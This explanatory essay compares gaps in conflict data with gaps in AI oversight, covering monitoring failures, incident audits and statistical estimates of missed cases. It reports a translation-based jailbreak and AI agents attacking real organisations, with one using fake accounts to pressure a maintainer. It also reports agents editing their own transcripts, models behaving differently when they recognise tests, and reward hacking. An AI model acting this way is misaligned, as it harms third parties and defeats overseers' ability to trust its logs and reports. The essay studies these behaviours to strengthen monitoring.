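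Facebook admitted it had been too slow. It commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), published it in November 2018 and agreed with its conclusion that Facebook had not done enough. It also expanded its team to about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers. Facebook said that, of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the summer of 2018, it had found 63% before any user reported it, up from 13% in late 2017.

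The rise suggests that the software had improved, but it doesn't show how much hate speech Facebook still missed, because the percentage covers only posts the company removed. Suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts and the company removes 4,000, having found 3,880 of them itself. It can report a rate of 97%, although 96% of the hateful posts are still online. Facebook's actual figures were similar. It was publishing a rate of about 97% worldwide, while an internal document revealed by the former employee Frances Haugen in 2021 estimated that it acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech.

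Facebook replied that a better measure was prevalence, the share of all views that are of hate speech, which it put at about 5 in 10,000. It estimates prevalence from a sample of views, so the measure can include posts that nobody flagged. But reviewers still have to understand the posts in the sample, and a worldwide average can hide a crisis in one country. If a country accounts for 1% of all views and 1% of the views there are of hate speech, it adds only 1 view in 10,000 to the worldwide figure.

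### Languages with little data

A later BSR assessment of how Meta, Facebook's parent company, moderated posts during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021 found gaps in both Arabic and Hebrew. Meta had software for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. It wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and may have sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. An analyst who counted removals would have overestimated the Arabic share of hostile speech, partly because the software searched only in Arabic. Meta responded by introducing a classifier to detect hostile speech in Hebrew.

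Safety tests of language models have had similar gaps. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated 520 harmful requests from English with a public translation tool and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4. The model gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English but 53% in Zulu. An attacker who could try several languages with little training data succeeded with 79%. A developer who tested only in English would have concluded that the safeguards almost always worked.

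GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but the lack of testing continued after its release. In 2025, Yong and other colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers on language-model safety from 2020 to 2024 and found that even widely spoken languages other than English received little attention. This gap is much easier to close than a gap in conflict data because researchers can run the tests from anywhere. They still need speakers of each language to judge the answers, because an automatic grader may be weak in the same languages as the model.

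### AI incident databases

Incident databases are supposed to show what goes wrong after AI is released. The public AI Incident Database relies mainly on news reports that volunteers submit and editors check. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in the news. When the monitor launched in 2023, it drew on a service that scanned English-language articles. Both projects depend on journalists, but the first uses human coding, roughly as ACLED does, and the second uses automated coding, roughly as GDELT does.

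AI incidents are also harder for victims to recognize than attacks on villages. Villagers know that gunmen have attacked them, but a person denied a loan by a model may never learn that a model was involved. A country with few recorded AI incidents could therefore have safe systems, few reporters, or many people who don't know what happened to them, and counts by country or language can't show which.

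In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tried to measure how often AI failures go unnoticed at first. Of 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and other public sources, 53% were silent, meaning people discovered them only weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. In one, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had made up. In another, Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger about a refund policy that did not exist, and a tribunal held the airline liable.

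The true share of silent failures is probably higher than 53%, because the sample includes only failures that someone eventually discovered. Nineteen of the 36 were silent. If people discover only one in five silent failures but all failures of other kinds, those 19 represent 95, and silent failures make up 85% of the total. The one in five is a guess, and we can't estimate the real proportion from these 36 incidents. The 53% also depends on Bajaj's categories, one of which counts as silent by definition. The figure for the 36 is better than one for the full set of 50, because some of the 50 are synthetic composites, although the abstract describes the set as "real-world".

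*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential failures are quiet, because they look plausible and build up over time across several parts of an organisation. The paper presents this as a perspective and does not estimate how common such failures are. Incident databases are unlikely to show this either, because quiet failures are the hardest for journalists to notice.

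Bajaj also separates failures that people could have caught by measuring an available signal from failures that no available signal could reveal. This distinction is useful but depends on what counts as available. Bajaj puts a bug in a popular training library in the second group, yet a contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification.

### Where nobody looked

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had an eleven-month gap in its monitoring that better logging would have prevented. It uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the record of flagged conversations on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers.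 About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, in many cases inadequately.

Anthropic therefore could not infer anything about misuse from the absence of flagged conversations during that time. The company published a risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and now admits that it didn't consider these platforms as a source of risk in that report.

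Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

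This was a serious review, but it checked what the model flagged much more thoroughly than what it did not flag. The 30 random transcripts from the red-teaming group showed no misuse, but up to about 10% of the group, or roughly 38 transcripts, could still involve misuse. This matters because Anthropic says that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a red-teaming job. The Next Web also does not describe any check of a random sample of the conversations that Sonnet 5 did not flag. Without one, nobody can say what share of dangerous conversations the model caught.

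Anthropic says the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also raised its February rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist. Anthropic learned of a separate failure on the same platforms from an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic says it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

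Anthropic also misjudged what its models could access during cybersecurity tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have gone online. It announced them on 30 July 2026. In August, staff collecting files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in a follow-up letter which models and dates the 141,006 runs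 covered and whether it could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but the test is small, because a search with a 50% chance of detecting each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. The staff who designed the search also knew what those four looked like, so it may be worse at finding incidents of a different kind.

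Anthropic responded by pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, adding a classifier to monitor them, and extending its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable models as agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI also misjudged how well it had contained its models. In August 2026, METR found that OpenAI agents believed to be isolated had been communicating. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) later addressed the incident.

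### What the monitoring tools could miss

Monitoring can miss misuse even when it is switched on and staff read the results. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that prompts Claude, after each response, to say whether the conversation involves a harmful request. Anthropic has used the tool since June 2026, and it has revealed large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had not identified.

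The new tool flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another program, so any misuse that both miss lowers neither percentage. The tool also wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, a precision of 7%. A priority score helps staff choose which flagged conversations to read. Self-assessment also depends on the model reporting honestly on its own conversations, so it is better suited to catching misuse by people than misconduct by the model.

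The longest argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is about misconduct by the model. It concerns misalignment, which Anthropic defines as a process inside a model that could influence its output and that a reasonable person with full understanding would find, for example, unethical or clearly objectionable. Misalignment in this sense need not be observable, so even a complete log of a model's actions wouldn't provide every label.

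Anthropic breaks the risk down into the chance of misalignment, the harm it would cause and the share of that harm safeguards would not prevent. It argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have shown up in its tests, and that monitoring would probably limit much of the remaining harm. It rated the overall risk low, up from very low in February. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because recent incidents had made the company less certain.

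Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through these claims one by one. He summarises one as saying that a model would have to think about a harmful plan so often that monitoring would catch it at least once. If monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each of 100 attempts, and the chances are independent, it will catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. But if every attempt has a feature that the monitor can't recognise, it could miss all 100.

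Mowshowitz also points out that the evidence against covert abilities comes largely from tests, which a model with such abilities might recognise as tests. He still thinks the models probably lack strong covert abilities for now. His most concrete objection is that Anthropic relies on noticing trouble, yet did not notice that its models had internet access until events at OpenAI prompted a review. This objection does not depend on his count of 141,006 occasions of unintended access, which is a slight overstatement because Anthropic described those as runs in which access might have been possible.

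Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the monitoring in METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

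The reason for the low rating matters because models keep getting more capable. If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, it could rise with the next model, and the people responsible for noticing would depend on methods that METR doubts. METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that the company announced for later evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says the company redacted nothing and no conclusions changed.

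### Evidence that stays inside the company

Outsiders can't always check such conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR saw extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions.

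Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides are very uncertain how to put it together. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Because the evidence is redacted, readers have to trust METR's judgement of it, and an outside scientist who disagreed would have little to work with.

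Redactions on this scale are not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But that report dealt with the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies, which may involve fewer commercial secrets than the speed of research does.

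Anthropic's August report also includes criticism of its own redactions. The company gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the model's review found the section largely faithful but more reassuring in one place than the full record supported. The review also criticized Anthropic for completely redacting one of the incidents most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not publish the incident. A Claude model is not an independent reviewer of Claude models, though its criticism here went against the company's interest.

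Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks outsiders need the evidence itself, because other scientists can't tell a careful investigation from an overly friendly one if evaluators publish only a verdict. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable and that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants readers to be able to judge for themselves what the findings mean.

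In an earlier outside review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the models, and METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". This is the same mistake as entering a zero for a district nobody reported on, and in a small survey even one answer can matter.

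METR said it would probably have rejected the claim if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any key field. The tests are good evidence, but the lack of reports is weaker evidence, because a company that had automated an important part of its research might well keep that secret.

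## Which corrections carry over from conflict data to AI oversight?

Companies can log almost everything an AI agent writes and does, while nobody keeps such a log of a war. Several corrections that conflict analysts can rarely use are therefore practical for AI systems. They still depend on reviewers recognising harm, and some fail if a system behaves differently while people are checking it.

### Auditing a random sample

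Auditing conflict data can mean sending investigators to remote villages. An AI developer can audit its systems by having people read a random sample of transcripts from its own logs, provided the readers can tell whether each transcript contains a problem.

Random audits work well for common failures, such as work reports that leave out obstacles, but they are poor at ruling out rare disasters. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins, about 472 million got only a first scan for signs of internet access. If staff read 3,000 of those at random and found nothing, up to 0.1% of the 472 million, or about 470,000 transcripts, could still contain a break-in. Staff would have to read about a quarter of the 472 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten break-ins.

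A developer can learn more from each run it reviews by oversampling those where serious harm was possible, such as runs in which the model had passwords or internet access, and then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues tested ways to stop GPT-4 from slipping hidden flaws into code, and used a small number of audits on the code that looked most suspicious. Auditing suspicious code catches more sabotage than auditing at random, but the number of catches doesn't show how much the monitor missed.

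### Planting cases with known answers

Planted cases measure a reviewer's detection rate directly. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the method for software in 1972. Engineers add known faults to a program and count how many the testers find. If the testers find 80 of 100 planted faults and also 8 real ones, their detection rate is 80%, and the program probably had about 10 real faults.

Conflict researchers could plant test cases only near the end of the reporting chain. They could add invented news reports to the ones a coder reads, but that wouldn't show whether a witness could reach a phone to report an event. An AI developer can test much more of the chain by running a model set up to misbehave inside the monitored system and checking whether anyone notices.

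Researchers have tried this with AI. At OpenAI, McAleese and colleagues (2024) had people insert bugs into code to compare how well human and AI reviewers found them. At Anthropic, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the four teams asked to discover it succeeded. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated version of this exercise, in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model.

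The estimate of missed cases assumes that planted cases are as hard to find as real ones. If the testers in Mills's example found only 20% of the real faults, the 8 they found would imply 40 real faults in total, not 10. Gaube and colleagues point out that finding errors depends on both the overseer's ability and how detectable the errors are, so a detection rate measured on easy cases doesn't carry over to hard ones.

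Reviewers may also be more alert in an exercise than in routine work. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An auditing team that knows a model has a hidden objective has an even easier task. A developer would get a more realistic detection rate by planting a few test cases in reviewers' ordinary work without telling them.

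Anthropic avoided the problem of unrealistic cases by testing its monitors on three real incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository for Python programs, while repeatedly stating that its environment was a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably. Its new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, caught the other two incidents but would have missed this one, because the reasoning led them to conclude that no real people were at risk.

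A planted case in which the model wrote openly about causing harm would not have exposed that weakness. People can plant only the failures they think of, and Anthropic admits that before these incidents it had never tested a hacking exercise that seemed partly simulated and partly real and that couldn't be solved using only the permitted targets. Three cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but enough to show that the offline monitors had a serious gap.

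### Comparing what different reviewers find

The list-overlap formula can also estimate how many faults no reviewer found. If one team finds 30 faults in an AI system, another finds 20, and 12 of these are the same, the formula gives an estimate of 12 faults that neither team found.

Software engineers have used this method since at least 1992, when Eick and colleagues at AT&T applied it to software design reviews. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (2000) checked such estimates against real inspections. They found that with too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. They recommended a version that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. Otherwise, the easy faults that everyone finds make the overlap between inspectors' lists too large, just as city deaths do in lists of war victims.

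It is not known whether the method works as well for AI misbehaviour. A language model may fail on one attempt and not on the next, whereas the faults in a software design stay the same while inspectors read it. Two teams also have to agree on what counts as the same fault. If one reports that a model lies about deleted files and the other reports that it hides mistakes, the overlap depends on how broadly they define a fault. A simple test would be to plant 50 faults and check whether the formula gives about 50.

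The test of Claude's self-assessments already compares two incomplete lists of harmful conversations. If all the stronger classifier's flags were correct and the two programs missed cases independently, the 78% detection rate that Zhang and colleagues measured would also hold for harmful conversations that the classifier missed. But if 30% of harmful conversations were disguised well enough that both programs missed them, and the classifier caught all the others, self-assessment would still agree with 78% of the classifier's flags but catch only 55% of all harmful conversations.

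Reviewers with a common origin are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Developers often build the monitors for their internal agents from their own models, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). Mahran cites evidence that an AI judge gives higher scores to a model whose mistakes resemble the judge's own. Such judges resemble conflict datasets that rely on the same news agency, whose agreement shows little about what the agency missed.

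Buying a monitor from another company may not help much. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when the models came from different companies. Programs written separately by people also share failures. In 1986, Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions of a program on a million test inputs, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

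Testers can also estimate unseen faults from a single series of tests. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, and Marcel Böhme applied it to software testing in *STADS* (2018). The chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure is roughly

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of tests.

If 10,000 tests of a chatbot reveal 60 kinds of failure, 15 of them only once, the estimated chance that the next conversation will show a new kind is 15 in 10,000, or 0.15%. In a million similar conversations, about 1,500 would show a kind of failure that never appeared in the tests. The estimate holds only if later conversations resemble the tests, which they don't if attackers search for weak points or if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. It also covers only failures that the testers can recognise.

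### Reporting how much anyone watched

A count of incidents means little without the amount of activity behind it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that 9 of the 10 involved Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the runs. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and about 1% for the other models combined, a difference that the total of 10 does not show.

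If monitors cover only part of a system's activity, the expected number of incidents found is

real incidents × share of activity monitored × detection rate.

If a company monitors 60% of its agents' work and catches half of the incidents there, it catches about 30% of all incidents. If it finds 6, it has probably had about 20. That 30% corresponds to the reporting probability in conflict data, the chance that an event gets recorded. Conflict analysts can seldom measure the share of events that are monitored or the rate at which those are detected, but an AI developer can count what it monitors and measure detection with planted cases. It could therefore publish both figures alongside the number of incidents it finds.

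The calculation assumes that unmonitored work is about as risky as monitored work, which may be wrong. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, the filters and records were off, and many users had been poorly vetted even though the company classed their chats as internal use. A breakdown by type of use would be more informative than one overall percentage, much as ACLED's list of gaps is more useful because it names countries and dates.

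monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that outside evaluators work inside a company and test whether its monitors really cover all internal use. Apollo Research, the safety organisation behind the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, similarly calls for independent tests of monitors and for companies to disclose under-reporting, but says that nobody has yet validated the framework. Coverage figures have an obvious drawback, which is that they could show an attacker, or a misbehaving model, where nobody is watching. Companies could give the details to evaluators and publish the totals.

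### Adding a different kind of observer

In the earlier example of attacks in a city and the countryside, fire data added more than radar because they detected attacks that the media missed. Mahran proves a general version of this for AI oversight. An extra monitor helps reviewers tell cases apart only if it separates two cases that no existing monitor separates.

Security staff discovered AISI's incident when they noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Measuring traffic is cruder than reading a model's reasoning, but nothing the model writes in its reasoning can stop a traffic alarm from going off. It can also miss serious damage done by an agent that sends very little data.

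Some researchers now read a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool in which one part describes a snapshot of this activity in words and another tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description. Training rewards both parts when the rebuilt snapshot closely matches the original. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model apparently recognised a test without saying so, and other methods supported these findings.

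The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a plausible description could still be misleading. Both parts also start as copies of the model under study, so they may share some of its blind spots, although they have the advantage of receiving different evidence than a monitor that reads transcripts does.

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports finding a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (a model cheating to get a better score) and building detectors for it. Goodfire sells such tools, so independent tests with planted cheating would be valuable.

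Monitoring models' internal activity is becoming more important because their written reasoning may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team considers them too unreliable to be a main defence. That seems right, because these monitors can supply leads that others miss, but a lack of alarms from them is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

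### Running the same test again

Researchers can often restart an AI agent from a point in its log, change one piece of information and see whether it acts differently. Conflict data allows no equivalent test, because nobody can rerun a war with working phone lines to see which attacks would have reached the news.

AISI did this with its most serious run, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, while treating that person as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) restarted the model just before it submitted the code and edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. A simulator without internet access produced the results of the model's actions.

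After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. It still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The replay makes a simple mistake about who was real a much less convincing explanation for the attack in the original log. It also shows that a model's answers to questions are a poor substitute for watching what it does.

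Replays can also show when a good outcome was lucky. In one Anthropic incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, it continued the attack in most cases. A reviewer with only the original log would have thought the model could be relied on to stop.

Sometimes a replay isn't possible. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated but could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). Developers who want to be able to run replays need to keep the model and its environment as well as the transcripts.

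### When a model recognises a test

A model may notice that a replay is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 invented hacking challenges and counted how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The researchers could not confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of samples.

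Recognising a simulation can also raise the measured rate. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of samples, but in 89% it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had thought a real person was at risk. A low rate doesn't always indicate restraint, either. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it saw practical obstacles, and it might deliver one where attacking is easier.

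Rates also vary with the test. In Anthropic's recreations of its own and other companies' incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, far more often than in AISI's challenges. These figures don't reliably estimate how often the models would attack in ordinary use, but both sets of tests showed a large gap between these two models and Mythos 5.

Researchers can try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but the rate of misalignment rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers weakened an internal signal associated with recognising tests. The suppression was only partial, so 8% could still be too low. Changing a model's internal activity could also alter its behaviour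 in other ways, so the figure isn't ground truth, but it is good evidence that the original zero was misleading.

### Concealment by armed groups and by AI

People also hide violence, and in Gibilisco and Steinberg's 2023 model of official admissions, under-reporting by the government and by the organisation that may investigate it tends to rise and fall together. Records from opposing sides can therefore have gaps in the same places, even if neither side copied the other.

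In the model, the risk of discovery gives the government a reason to be honest, and it might also work on AI agents. A developer could audit a random share of its agents' reports during training and penalise omissions. That might make the agents more honest, or it might teach them to hide things the auditors don't check. Testing the agents on planted cases of a kind absent from training would help show which had happened.

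Logs are better evidence than most records of war, but only if the system under review can't change them. Henry quotes METR's finding that OpenAI's agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they mistakenly believed a scoring program would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations. All were small, but METR could not rule out better ones it had missed.

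Mahran proves that if reviewers compare the sources of evidence, a model that controls one of them, such as its written reasoning, can hide only what the sources it doesn't control also fail to reveal. A developer could therefore keep a second record of commands and network traffic on a machine that the agents can't reach, and check the transcripts against it. Satellite archives give conflict researchers a similar safeguard, because gunmen who cut a village's phone line can't delete satellite images of its burned houses.
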